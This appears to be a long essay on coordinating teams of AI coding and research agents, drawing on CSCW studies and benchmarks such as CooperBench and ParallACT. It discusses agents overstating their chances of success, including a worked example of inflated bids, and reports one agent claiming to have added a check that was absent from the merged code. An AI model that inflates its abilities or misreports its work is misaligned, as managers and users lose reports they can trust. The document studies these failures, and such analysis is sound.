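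The planner did the most per dollar, but the Claude orchestrator completed the most orders. That orchestrator is effectively a single agent controlling six cooks, since everything it knows is in one context and the cooks make no decisions. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the arrangement from that of the models, because Claude made every decision as orchestrator, while Llama made most of them under the planner. No team had Claude deciding separately for each cook. Changing the model in charge from GPT-4o to Claude affected the number of completed orders more than changing from orchestrator to planner did.

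In a third experiment, Claude planned for cooks that ran on different models. It struggled to work out during the game which cooks were better. When the experimenters told it how often each model's actions succeeded, the team completed more orders per dollar, especially with weaker cooks. Psychologists call this kind of knowledge transactive memory, and people build it up by working together for a long time.

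### When an agent overstates its ability

A manager without such records can ask the agents, as in the Contract Net, but the allocation then depends on how accurate their answers are. Suppose a job succeeds only if two tasks both succeed, and each of two agents has time for only one task. Agent A succeeds at task 1 with probability 0.9 and at task 2 with probability 0.8. For agent B, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. One agent's failure does not affect the other's chance of success.

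| Assignment | True chance that both succeed | Chance if B bids 0.9 on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A does task 2, B does task 1 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| A does task 1, B does task 2 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

If both agents bid honestly, the manager should give A task 2, even though A is slightly worse at it than at task 1, because B is so poor at task 2. If B bids 0.9 on task 2, the other assignment appears better, and choosing it cuts the job's real chance of success by more than half. Any bid from B above about 0.62 on task 2 has the same effect.

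Honest bids are not enough if the manager awards one task at a time. A makes the highest bid on task 1 and wins it, which leaves B with task 2. The manager has to compare whole assignments instead. If A had time to do both tasks, or the manager could afford a second copy of A, the chance of success would be 0.72 and B would not be needed.

Some overconfidence is harmless. If every bid is 10 percent too high, both products rise by the same factor and the better assignment still has the higher one. Overconfidence does harm when agents exaggerate most on the tasks they are worst at, or when one agent exaggerates more than another.

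In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were somewhat better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

Each model then received a series of nine contracts, which it could accept or decline. If it accepted, it gained a dollar for success and lost a dollar for failure. Each model was able to solve about half of the tasks, and it saw its earlier results. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made roughly nothing. The models' decisions were fairly rational given their estimates of their own chances of success, so the main problem was the estimates.

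Estimates of whether an agent will succeed are worse for longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a separate agent, running on the same model as the working agent, predict whether the working agent would succeed on each of 100 demanding software tasks. Before work began, Gemini 3 Pro's predictions put the average chance of success at 99 percent, but it solved only 22 percent of the tasks.

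They also measured how often a successful task had received a higher estimate than a failed one, where guessing would score 0.5. Estimates made before the work scored between 0.53 and 0.64. Estimates made after seeing the finished code scored slightly lower for all three models tested, though with 100 tasks these differences may be due to chance. Such estimates would give a manager very little help in choosing between agents.

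A small model in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) gave even less informative estimates. At the start of each of 64 simulated household tasks, it put its chance of success at exactly 0.50. Its estimates became more useful as it worked, but an agent has to bid on a task before starting it.

Managers can correct bids using past results. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, ran auctions in which models bid for steps of a larger problem. Their system compares a model's stated confidence with how often it was right on similar problems, and replaces the stated figure with a corrected probability, p. The bid is then

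b = p^γ − β·C,

where C is the cost of using the model, β sets how much cost matters, and γ, which is at most 1, makes small differences between high probabilities count for less. The highest bid wins.

The auction did worse than a single model on four of five tests without the correction and better on all five with it, but some of these gains are weak evidence. The gain on scientific programming was only 0.2 percentage points, and the past results for that test came from a different kind of programming. The gain on a 30-problem mathematics contest amounts to about one extra problem. On a broad test of knowledge, accuracy rose from 68.1 to 71.9 percent, but half of that gain came from splitting the questions into steps, and 1.2 points came from a version that adjusted its estimates using the correct answers.

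The largest gain was on questions about scientific papers, where the share of answers that met a strict standard rose from 48.2 to 56.9 percent. One model was better at finding the relevant material and the other at reasoning about it, so choosing between them could improve the results.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise recommends that bids include an agent's success rate on similar tasks. The evidence so far supports this, but an agent's record helps only if the new task resembles the old ones. If the task is unfamiliar, a manager may do better to test the agent on a small piece of it first.

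### What a delegation has to say

Choosing the right agent helps little if that agent misunderstands the task. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an orchestrated team of agents that answers questions by searching the web. The orchestrator, called the lead agent, reads the subagents' first findings and can then start more subagents or finish. Another agent then matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

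At first, Anthropic's lead agent could give brief instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage." ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude*, a summary of Anthropic's advice, explains that without detailed descriptions the subagents duplicated work and left gaps. A subagent starts with little beyond its instructions, so it may not know why the user asked the question or what the other subagents are searching for. Anthropic recommends giving each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries (quoted in Willison, 2025).

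In one of its test questions, Anthropic asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. Good instructions for one subagent might be to find the current directors of 15 named companies, preferably from the companies' own websites, and list them in a table with names, companies and sources. The instructions might also include a limit of 40 searches and a note that other subagents are covering the remaining companies. Without the required format, one subagent might include former directors while another leaves them out, and without the list of companies, two subagents might research the same one.

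The limit on searches matters because early versions of the system sometimes searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. They also started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, and the subagents distracted one another with too many updates. An agent therefore needs to know which part of the job other agents are handling, but it rarely needs continuous updates on their progress.

On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2 percent better than Opus 4 alone. Teams typically used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents (about 15 times as many as a chat, compared with about four times). Anthropic attributes the improvement mainly to these extra tokens. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information, the number of tokens explained 80 percent of the variation in performance.

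The 90.2 percent gain therefore does not measure how much good delegation contributes. In Kim and colleagues' study, the best team's advantage on web research was only 9.2 percent with equal budgets. The tests differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the 90.2 percent gain came from the larger budget.

Anthropic was more cautious in a later account. It said that a team costs three to ten times as much as a single agent for equivalent tasks, and often takes longer overall because it does so much more work. It recommended teams more for thoroughness than for speed. Some developers spent months building elaborate teams before finding that better instructions to a single agent worked equally well.

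Delegation can also keep unnecessary detail out of the orchestrator's context. In Anthropic's example, an agent helping a customer with a faulty product needs to look up the order. A subagent can read more than 2,000 tokens of order history and return only the 50 to 100 that matter. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) considers this the main reason to use subagents in long jobs and recommends explicit rules for when to delegate, but bases the argument on one incident.

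### Answering for a part

Strauss observed that people who accept responsibility for a task usually get some discretion over how to do it and become accountable for the result. Someone else keeps the authority to monitor, assess and correct the work. If a nurse forgets to explain breathing exercises to a patient, colleagues can ask why, and the nurse may remember next time or face discipline.

Agents have discretion too, since a subagent chooses what to search for or how to write its code. Accountability is harder to reproduce because many subagents end when they return their results. Nobody can question them later, and punishing them would achieve nothing. A long-lived agent can at least explain or correct its work while it still has the relevant history in its context.

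The remaining work is mostly knowing which agent did what and which must fix it. In the Contract Net, the manager monitors the contractor, can end the contract, and can announce the task again if the contractor fails. Co-Coder returns each failed test to the owner of the faulty file. But the agent with the faulty part may not have caused the fault. For example, an engineer agent may have followed a planner's mistaken specification exactly. Qi and colleagues point out that errors spread from agent to agent, which makes it hard to find the one responsible, especially in long jobs.

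Someone therefore has to check the parts before other agents build on them. Anthropic recommends a separate agent for this, which receives the result, the criteria it must meet and the tools to test it. A checker asked only whether the work is good will tend to approve anything. The checker does not need to know how the other agent produced the result. It most often fails by running one or two tests and declaring success, so Anthropic tells it to run the full set.

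According to lecture slides from UT Austin, a reviewer with a fresh context is more willing to criticise because it did not make the choices it is judging. Kaddour and colleagues' results suggest that a fresh context is not enough. Their reviewers were separate agents that saw only the task and the finished code, yet their average estimates of the chance that the code was correct ranged from 61 to 77 percent, when the true rates were 22 to 35 percent. Using a different model as the reviewer did not solve the problem, since reviewers were also overconfident about other models' code.

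Asking reviewers to look for bugs helped more. They confidently approved 45 percent of failed solutions, down from 72 percent, while the cost of a review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. With GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the new instructions lowered the estimates for good and bad code almost equally, so the reviewer became more cautious but no better at telling good code from bad. The other two models seemed to get better at this, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

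Anthropic reports that more capable orchestrators, such as Claude Opus 4.5, can increasingly judge their subagents' work without a separate checker. But Opus 4.5 was one of the overconfident reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study, where it could read the code but not run the tests. An orchestrator responsible for the whole job therefore has good reason to ask for test results as well as a reviewer's opinion.

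## Keeping parallel work aligned while it is under way

Even a good division of work leaves some dependencies between workers, and more appear as the work goes on. Workers who are busy at the same time have to keep their work compatible until the parts are finished. This alignment of work is unrelated to the alignment of an AI's values. It corresponds to the middle verbs in Schmidt and Bannon's list, which the short formula omits. People who work side by side do much of it with little talk.

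### A control room on the London Underground

Heath and Luff (1991), in *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, used field observation, interviews and video to study the staff who run the Bakerloo Line. A line controller manages the gaps between trains and tries to keep the service to a paper timetable. An information assistant at the same desk announces changes to passengers. Both can see a large diagram of the line, with lights showing where the trains are, and screens showing the platforms.

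The two jobs depend closely on each other, because the assistant has to tell passengers about most of what the controller changes. Yet the controller rarely has to tell the assistant anything. According to AcaWiki's summary of the study, *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, each overhears the other's phone calls, works out what is happening and acts on it. Heath and Luff called this surreptitious monitoring, because each person follows the other's work while seeming to attend only to their own.

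The person being observed helps the observer keep track. A controller who is revising the timetable mutters the numbers aloud, so the assistant can follow the changes without a conversation. When phoning a driver, the controller may also phrase things so that the assistant picks them up. Each also watches for the other's mistakes. In one episode, a controller busy with a phone call was missing a crisis on the line, and the assistant drew attention to it by glancing rapidly back and forth between the line diagram and a monitor. A spoken correction might have intruded on the controller's job.

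A glance like that means something only to someone who knows how the day has gone so far, including what has broken down and how the timetable has changed. Heath and Luff called this shared knowledge the "natural history of the day". They also warned against giving each person a separate display, because nobody could then tell from a colleague's glance what the colleague was looking at. Their journal article on the same control rooms, *Collaboration and control* (1992), describes these practices as tacit.

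CSCW researchers call this kind of attention mutual awareness. In *The critical role of workplace studies in CSCW*, Schmidt (1998) says it involves monitoring colleagues' activities, making one's own work appropriately visible, and directing attention to anomalies. Visibility has to be appropriate because displaying every difficulty would add to colleagues' work. Competent workers therefore keep most of what they do out of sight; they "dampen the noise" and show only what others need. This requires knowing roughly what the others are trying to do. Anthropic's early subagents lacked this skill and distracted one another with too many updates.

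Schmidt complained that the operating systems of the 1990s treated work as something people did alone, so designers had to build awareness of others' work into each application separately. Parallel coding agents often work in similar environments. In the two experiments described below, each agent edited its own copy of the code and could not see the other's edits. The agents could communicate only by message, if at all.

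### CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) tests this situation with 652 tasks from 12 open-source projects. In each task, two agents must each add one feature to the same program. The two features affect overlapping code but are compatible, which the researchers proved by writing a joint solution for each group of features. The features are small, with an average of 52 changed lines.

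Each agent sees only its own feature. It can send a message at any time, and the message appears in the other agent's context at its next step. When both agents have finished, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. If a plain merge fails, the program tries keeping both sides' lines, and then has a small language model resolve the conflict. For comparison, Khatua and colleagues gave both features to a single agent.

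| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

All five models date from 2025, so the percentages describe agents now more than a year old. The three strongest succeeded between two fifths and three fifths less often when they worked in pairs.

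On 46 easier tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30 percent with four. Some decline is unavoidable if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. But if the features failed independently, the two-agent rate would imply about 57 percent for three agents and 47 percent for four. The actual decline was steeper, although the tasks came from only three groups of features.

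Khatua and colleagues then ran the pairs without the message channel, and success hardly changed. GPT-5 succeeded on 27.9 percent of tasks either way, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better without messages (27.3 percent against 25.9). Messages did prevent some conflicts, and with GPT-5 they raised the share of tasks that succeeded after a plain merge from 13.9 to 20.4 percent. But the later merging steps could repair most of the extra conflicts that arose without messages, so the final results were nearly the same. Some agents spent a fifth of their steps on messages.

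In one case, two agents were extending a function that groups items, such as users by city. One was adding an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different cities, and the other an option to reverse the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. The first agent made the function ignore capitalization by default. The second reported the opposite default in a message, and neither noticed the contradiction.

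Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents are good at spatial coordination (who edits which lines) but neglect semantic coordination (what the code should do). Their instructions to the agents probably contributed to this neglect. They told the agents to name exact files and line numbers, divide files into non-overlapping ranges, and prevent merge conflicts. They did not tell the agents to agree on default values or on how the features should behave together.

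### Three ways to fail a partner

The researchers read 50 failed runs and sorted them into three groups by cause. In 42 percent, an agent had wrong expectations of its partner. The partner had clearly described its work, but the agent carried on as though that work were not happening. In one run, an agent was adding a pattern for recognising identifiers and warned its partner not to add it too. The partner added it anyway, and its incorrect version ended up in the merged program.

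In another 32 percent, an agent broke a commitment. For example, one agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported doing so, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner could not have found out, because it had no access to the first agent's copy. Poor communication caused the remaining 26 percent. One agent, for instance, asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer.

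In the first two groups, the necessary message usually arrived, and the trouble came afterwards. An information assistant in the control room can see from the lights on the diagram that a train has moved, without having to take the controller's word for it. Khatua and colleagues recommend a comparable check for agents, such as pasting the first line of a new function into the message so that the partner can compare it with its own code.

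Successful pairs sometimes coordinated this way unprompted, confirming a division of roles or assigning themselves precise ranges of lines. Some negotiated, with one agent proposing two complete plans for dividing the work and the other choosing between them. These agents could bargain because they were peers, unlike subagents that are assigned tasks, but they rarely did.

### Two people ask for changes to the same code

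The agents in CooperBench knew they had a partner. But in a large company, two developers may each ask their own agent for a change without knowing about the other's request. Each agent has its own principal, the person on whose behalf it works, and nobody has divided a job between them. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues studied this case in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (November 2026), using ParallACT, a benchmark with 155 pairs of requests.

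In 85 of the pairs, the requests are contradictory, meaning that the obvious solutions clash, though a careful programmer could still satisfy both. One pair concerns a function in Ansible, a tool for managing computers, that checks whether a piece of text is a valid variable name. The first request is for stricter rules that reject accented letters and reserved words such as "True". The second is for an optional setting that accepts names with dots, such as "foo.bar". One agent rewrites the inside of the function, while the other adds the setting to the old version. Each change passes its own tests, but merging them produces a conflict. The right answer is one function with both the stricter rules and the new setting.

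The other 70 pairs are complementary, meaning that the two changes have to share an interface. In one pair, from a security scanner called Vuls, the first request is to recognise a type of network switch and give it a standard name. The second is to choose software names according to the hardware Vuls has recognised. When two agents worked on these requests without knowing about each other, the second agent wrote its own code to recognise the switch. That code overlapped with the first agent's, and the combined program failed.

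The researchers wrote 27 pairs by hand and had GPT 5.6 Sol write the other 128, which they then reviewed. For every contradictory pair, they confirmed that a joint solution existed and that merging two separate solutions did not produce one.

They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the pairs, 50 contradictory and 35 complementary. The agents either took turns on one copy of the code or worked in parallel on separate copies. Some parallel agents could write to each other freely. Others had instructions to treat messages as synchronisation points, announcing each planned change and checking it against the partner's plans before continuing. Messages went either through a shared file or to separate inboxes. The table gives the share of pairs in which the final program satisfied both requests. Cost is in tokens, weighted roughly by price, with a single agent's cost as 1.

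| Arrangement | Contradictory: success | Cost | Complementary: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Orchestrator with two subagents | 58% | 1.58 | 77% | 1.18 |
| One hand-off | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Four alternating turns | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Parallel, told that another agent exists | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
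| Parallel, free messages, shared file | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Parallel, free messages, inboxes | 30% | 1.61 | 69% | 1.32 |
| Parallel, synchronisation, shared file | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| Parallel, synchronisation, inboxes | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
| Parallel, messages and the partner's request | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

Working in parallel without awareness reduced success from 62 to 16 percent on contradictory pairs (p < 0.001) and from 86 to 57 percent on complementary ones (p = 0.02).

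Telling the agents about each other made no significant difference (p = 0.18 for contradictory pairs and 1.0 for complementary ones). Giving these agents a shared file for messages also made no significant difference, and the messages raised the cost by 18 to 43 percent. Agents that synchronised through inboxes did better on contradictory pairs than agents that didn't know about each other (p = 0.04), but at nearly twice the cost. The researchers made 18 comparisons on those pairs, so one p-value that low could easily be due to chance.

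The results are clearer for six other combinations of models and coding tools, all with open-weight models, because these were run on all 155 pairs. On contradictory pairs, average success was 19 percent whether or not the agents knew about each other, 24 percent with free messages and 27 percent with synchronisation. A single agent reached 60 percent. Messages therefore seem to help a little, but most of the gap with a single agent remains.

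A single hand-off, in which the second agent started from the first one's finished code, raised success on contradictory pairs from 16 to 54 percent (p < 0.001) with almost the same number of tokens. On complementary pairs, success rose from 57 to 77 percent, just short of significance (p = 0.065). Two more turns used 59 percent more tokens on contradictory pairs and 33 percent more on complementary ones, without significantly improving success. On contradictory pairs, the open-weight models did as well on average with one hand-off as with a single agent.

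For contradictory requests, a hand-off cost the equivalent of 2.2 single-agent runs per success, compared with about 7 for synchronised inboxes.

### Changes that work alone and fail together

Mediratta and colleagues distinguish competence failures, where an agent's change fails its own tests, from integration failures, where two agents' changes each pass alone but no combination of them does. Faulty code caused 92 percent of single-agent failures. When parallel agents had contradictory requests, 58 percent of failures were integration failures.

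When unaware agents worked on contradictory pairs, little of the loss came from a lack of competence. The first agent's change passed its own tests in 68 percent of pairs, the second agent's in 92 percent, and at least one of the two in 98 percent. Both changes therefore passed in 62 percent of pairs (68 + 92 − 98), the same as the success rate of a single agent given both requests. The combined program worked in only 16 percent.

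Letting agents run the tests while they worked did not solve this. When each agent could run its own tests, each agent's change passed in 98 percent of pairs, but the combined changes satisfied both requests in 38 percent. A single agent with both sets of tests succeeded in 98 percent.

Complementary pairs usually failed differently. In 53 percent of their failures, the changes merged without a conflict, but the two halves did not match in a name, a function's inputs or the form of the data. Such a mismatch violates Malone and Crowston's requirement that a product be usable by whoever receives it, and a tool that compares lines of text cannot detect it.

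Better merging might rescue some of this work. Mediratta and colleagues combined the changes in three ways and counted a pair as successful if any of the three worked. For unaware agents with contradictory requests, applying both sets of changes one after the other succeeded in 10 percent of pairs, an ordinary Git merge in 14 percent, and a merge by a language model in 16 percent. With synchronised inboxes, the figures were 22, 22 and 32 percent. None of these differences was significant for Opus 4.8. With the open-weight models, the average success rate for unaware agents rose from 9 percent with Git to 19 percent with a merge by a language model.

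The researchers conclude that merging afterwards recovers only a small part of the loss. But their merging model, which came from CooperBench, has only about half a billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model, and Khatua and colleagues deliberately trained it to clean up only trivial conflicts. The experiment did not include a strong agent with both requests, both sets of changes and permission to rewrite them. The hand-off came closest to this, and the second agent there did fairly well despite seeing only its own request.

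### When seeing a colleague's edits makes things worse

A failure specific to hand-offs was that the second agent sometimes deleted much of the first agent's work. The second agent removed at least half of the lines the first had just added in 23 percent of hand-offs with contradictory requests and 5 percent of those with complementary requests. After such an overwrite, the first agent's request was satisfied in 37 percent of runs, compared with 73 percent otherwise.

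Mediratta and colleagues found that overwrites rose from 15 to 30 percent of hand-offs when agents could see the edit history, which records what the other agent had changed. They had expected the history to make agents more careful. Among runs with four turns, the share in which one agent removed lines and the other put them back rose from 15 to 39 percent. Both increases were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The history also let an agent restore its own earlier version with a single command.

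Transcripts suggest this happened because agents who could see the history often compared the other agent's edits with their own request, decided the edits were a failed attempt at it, and replaced them. Agents without the history sometimes took the same lines to be an established part of the program and built on them.

The instructions made this mistake easy because they left out that the earlier agent had been working on a different request. The second agent learned from them that another agent had already worked in the repository and that the history would show what it had changed and why. A control room assistant can make sense of the controller's muttering because the assistant knows what a controller is trying to do. These agents could see the changes without knowing their purpose. Telling the second agent that the earlier edits served someone else's request might have prevented many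 of the overwrites.

The final result suffered less than the increase in overwriting might suggest. For Opus 4.8, the success rate on contradictory pairs after one hand-off was 54 percent without the history and 50 percent with it, a difference that may be due to chance. For the open-weight models, the success rate fell from 60 to 53 percent on average, and the drop was significant for two of the six combinations.

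### Messages that agents send early and read late

The parallel agents in ParallACT had to run a command to read their messages. Opus 4.8 usually sent its first message before editing anything (79 percent of the time for contradictory requests and 88 percent for complementary ones). But agents read only 21 to 23 percent of messages before making their own first edit, and never read about a third of them. Between 27 and 29 percent of messages arrived after the recipient had finished, which accounts for most of the unread ones. Agents mainly checked for messages at the beginning of their work, when the partner might not have written yet, and at the end, when the code was already written.

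Late reading can't be the whole explanation. CooperBench placed each message directly in the recipient's context, and success still did not improve, although it used older models.

The agents' messages were mostly relevant. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge the conversations. When the requests were contradictory, 88 percent of conversations dealt with the code that the two changes shared, and the agents reached a concrete agreement in 59 percent. When the requests were complementary, the figures were 76 and 74 percent. Khatua and colleagues, by contrast, had found many vague and inaccurate messages. Newer models may communicate better, but the tasks and instructions also differed.

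An agreement still did not guarantee compatible code. For contradictory requests, 61 percent of the runs with an agreement ended in a merge conflict, and only 19 percent of those succeeded. Sometimes both agents implemented the agreed design in the same function, but the merge failed because they used different variable names or quotation mark styles. In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other, or both avoided the disputed code. Chen and colleagues saw something similar in CollabSim, where agents accepted more trades without reliably filling more orders.

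Agents did much better when each also received its partner's request. In all 48 of the analysed conversations about contradictory requests, the agents then reached agreement, and in 85 percent they decided who would edit the disputed code. Merge conflicts fell from about two thirds of runs to less than a fifth. The success rate reached 56 percent, about the same as with a hand-off (54 percent), which used less than half as many tokens.

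Deciding on an owner seems to be the important step, because two agents who agree on a design can still both write it into the same place. The direct evidence is thin, however. Runs in which the agents chose an owner succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent of the others, but there were only 48 conversations, so the 29 percent must represent about two runs out of seven. In 15 percent of conversations, one agent took on both requests and the other withdrew, which left a single agent doing all the work after an expensive discussion.

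Knowing the partner's request may also not explain all of the improvement, because Mediratta and colleagues changed these agents' instructions in other ways at the same time. They told the agents that both sets of changes would be merged and that both requests had to hold afterwards, and they let them wait up to 90 seconds for a message. Agents in the ordinary messaging arrangements were told only that someone else was working on "a related requirement", which gave them no explicit reason to protect the other change. A fairer test would tell every pair about the merge and vary only whether each agent can see the other's request.

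### Taking turns when there are many agents

These results suggest that when there are two agents, one should finish before the other starts. This gives up the time that parallel work would save, and the loss grows with the number of agents. If 100 agents each need ten minutes with the same codebase, the last one waits 16 and a half hours. Mediratta and colleagues consider taking turns unworkable for organisations in which hundreds or thousands of developers use agents.

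Agents might not all have to join one queue, though. They could take turns only on the functions that more than one of them wants to change, much as airline clerks lock a single seat rather than the whole aircraft. That would suit the Ansible pair, where both requests name the same function. It would not reliably protect the Vuls pair, because the two reference solutions edit different lines and merge without conflict, even though each is useless for the new type of switch without the other. Somebody would have to understand both requests to know that those agents should take turns.

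An orchestrator could have that understanding. When one Opus 4.8 agent received both requests and passed them to two subagents, the results were not significantly worse than a single agent's. With the open-weight models, the orchestrated teams did worse than a single agent, with 46 versus 60 percent on contradictory pairs and 59 versus 72 percent on complementary ones. An orchestrator for a whole company would also have to collect every developer's request before work could start, and would itself become a bottleneck.

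How much effort to put into coordination depends on how often changes collide. Neither benchmark measures this, because the researchers chose pairs that would collide. If collisions are rare, it may be most efficient to let all the agents work in parallel and redo the few changes that fail. If they are common, waiting for a turn could be more efficient than making repairs. Mediratta and colleagues cite one study in which two agents working in parallel on Django, a framework for building websites, interfered with each other in most tasks.

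### Whether people would do better

Khatua and colleagues contrast their results with human teams, which they say usually become more productive when they gain members. They did not give any of their 652 tasks to a pair of people, and Mediratta and colleagues did not test human pairs either. The contrast may be right, but these experiments provide no evidence for it.

Two human programmers who could not see each other's code, could communicate only in writing and could not run the merged program might also do worse than one programmer assigned both features. Programmers on a real project can normally run the combined code and fix what breaks. Heath and Luff's study does not settle whether two people would do worse than one under these conditions, because it describes how experienced staff coordinate and does not measure how often they fail, or how one person would manage both jobs.

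Their study is more useful for describing what the agents lacked. Controllers and assistants can follow each other's work as it happens, and each knows what the other's work is for. In ParallACT, an "aware" agent has only been told that another agent exists. Khatua and colleagues suggest screen sharing as a richer channel for future experiments, which would let agents follow each other's work. The overwriting in ParallACT is a reason to also tell each agent what the other's work is for. Mediratta and colleagues tried showing an agent either the other agent's edits or the request behind them, but none of their arrangements gave both to two independent agents.

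## Shared documents and procedures that carry coordination

Staff in the Underground control room could coordinate by listening and watching because they were few and sat at one desk. Schmidt and Simone argued in *Coordination mechanisms* (1996) that talking and watching one another are not enough when many people's tasks depend on one another in complicated ways. People then introduce what Schmidt and Simone called a coordination mechanism, which has two parts. The protocol is a set of procedures and conventions for fitting the separate activities together. The artifact is a lasting object, such as a form, a card or a file, on which people write down the protocol or record its progress.

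Simone and Divitini describe the protocol in *Ariadne* (1997) as a "precomputation of task interdependencies". Somebody works out in advance which tasks depend on which, so the workers can rely on the result instead of working it out each time. The artifact keeps the protocol available to everyone, including people who were absent when the group agreed on it.

### The S4000 project

Schmidt and Simone took one of their main cases from Foss Electric, a Danish company that set out to build an instrument for testing raw milk to replace several specialised ones. The project, S4000, involved more than 50 people and about 8,000 components, and the instrument was the company's first with a built-in personal computer.

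The software caused the most trouble. Foss's programmers had previously worked alone or occasionally in pairs, but now eleven of them had to write one integrated program, which grew to about 200,000 lines. They shared offices and held the usual design meetings, but *Of maps and scripts* (Schmidt, 1999) reports that they still felt uninformed about the state of the project and, at the height of the crisis, almost abandoned their goals for the software.

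They responded by inventing a paper form for reporting bugs. Anyone who found a bug while testing described it on the form and gave a first diagnosis. Three designers, known as the spec-team, then decided which module probably contained the bug, how serious it was and when it had to be fixed. They passed the form to the designer of that module, who fixed the bug and reported back to the designer responsible for verifying and integrating the modules. Copies went into a binder that anyone could open. The group also set aside periods for integrating the modules, and the programmers took turns running them as "platform master".

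Schmidt points out that moving the form from one desk to another also moved the responsibility. A designer who received a form knew that the bug was now theirs, and everyone else could see this in the binder. The messages in ParallACT did not transfer responsibility in this way, since an agent could read one, agree with it and carry on as before.

Schmidt reports that the form and its procedures eased the crisis, but gives no figures, and the group introduced several measures together. The case is better evidence of why people adopt such mechanisms than of how well they work. The programmers tried shared offices and meetings first, and turned to forms only when about twenty people were finding and fixing bugs in the same program.

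### Making mechanisms that people can change and connect

Schmidt and Simone set two requirements for coordination mechanisms in software. Users must be able to change them, because every protocol will eventually run into a situation its designers did not foresee. The mechanisms must also be linkable to one another. For example, the S4000 bug form included a correction date, which was useful only if it fitted the schedule of integration periods. If the platform master moved a period, somebody had to reconsider the dates on the forms.

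Ariadne was a notation for building mechanisms that met these requirements. Each mechanism specified which roles could start, define or adapt it, and the rules for doing so. Those rules could call on another mechanism, so a group could require a vote before anyone changed its bug procedure. Designers first chose a grammar, meaning the kinds of element a mechanism could contain and how they could combine. In a grammar for negotiations, for instance, an acceptance or a counteroffer had to follow a request or an offer. Users then built mechanisms from the grammar and could leave parts unspecified until the work was under way.

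Divitini and colleagues proposed a multi-agent design for coordination mechanisms in 1995, and Simone and Divitini later implemented Ariadne as a multi-agent system called ABACO. CSCW research was therefore using ideas from agent research about thirty years before anyone put language models to work in teams. The agents of the 1990s were conventional programs that exchanged messages and ran the mechanisms while people did the work. In the coding teams of 2026, language models do the work, and conventional programs such as version control systems still run many of the mechanisms.

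### Maps and scripts

In the 1990s, many CSCW researchers doubted that software should regulate work through procedures. Their doubts came largely from Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), which describes plans as "resources for situated action". On this view, people consult a plan but decide what to do from the circumstances they face.

Suchman studied an accounting office where clerks had to match each purchase order with a delivery record and an invoice before paying. In one case the purchase order was missing. The delivery record listed eight items, the invoices on file showed payment for two, and the supplier was asking for payment for only two more. Two clerks worked out that one invoice had lost its first page, which covered the other four items. They paid the overdue bill and completed the records afterwards. Suchman concluded that orderly procedure was the product of the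 clerks' work, not a fixed structure underlying it.

Schmidt accepted the analysis of this case but not the general conclusion. The clerks were recovering from a breakdown, when standard procedures no longer apply, so the study shows little about how they used the procedure on an ordinary day. Schmidt also thought it risky to generalise from small groups, whose members can simply talk to one another.

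Schmidt's main counterexample was a factory called Repro Equipment, which coordinated cabinet production with a *kanban* (Japanese for "card") system. A card travelled with each container of parts. When a worker further down the line had used the parts, the card went back to whoever had made them, as an order to make another batch of the quantity written on it. Nobody could make parts without a card. Workers normally followed the card without discussing it or looking for reasons not to. Schmidt called a procedure used in this way a script, as opposed to a map. An airline pilot's checklist is also a script, because the pilot must complete every step once and in order.

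Scripts still leave room for judgment. The kanban system coped badly with large swings in demand, and a returning card sometimes triggered an order for parts that nobody would need for months. A forklift driver who had heard about a rush order might keep that card in a back pocket for a while. When managers found out, they approved enthusiastically, because the drivers were serving the purpose of the system. The drivers changed the script only temporarily, and it applied again as soon as the card went back into circulation.

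According to Schmidt, whether a procedure works as a map or a script depends on how far people can identify the dependencies in advance. Its role can also change from case to case. The accounting procedure may well have been a script for routine bills and a map for the bill with the missing page.

### What an agent's written instructions are

An agent's instructions look more like a script. Wilson Lin ran some of the largest coding teams of early 2026 at Cursor, which makes programming tools. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes agents as trained to follow instructions strictly and not override them, "even if they're bad". When Lin's instructions for building a web browser vaguely asked for "spec implementation", agents spent their time on features that hardly any website uses. They gave speed too little weight until the instructions mentioned it and the system enforced time limits.

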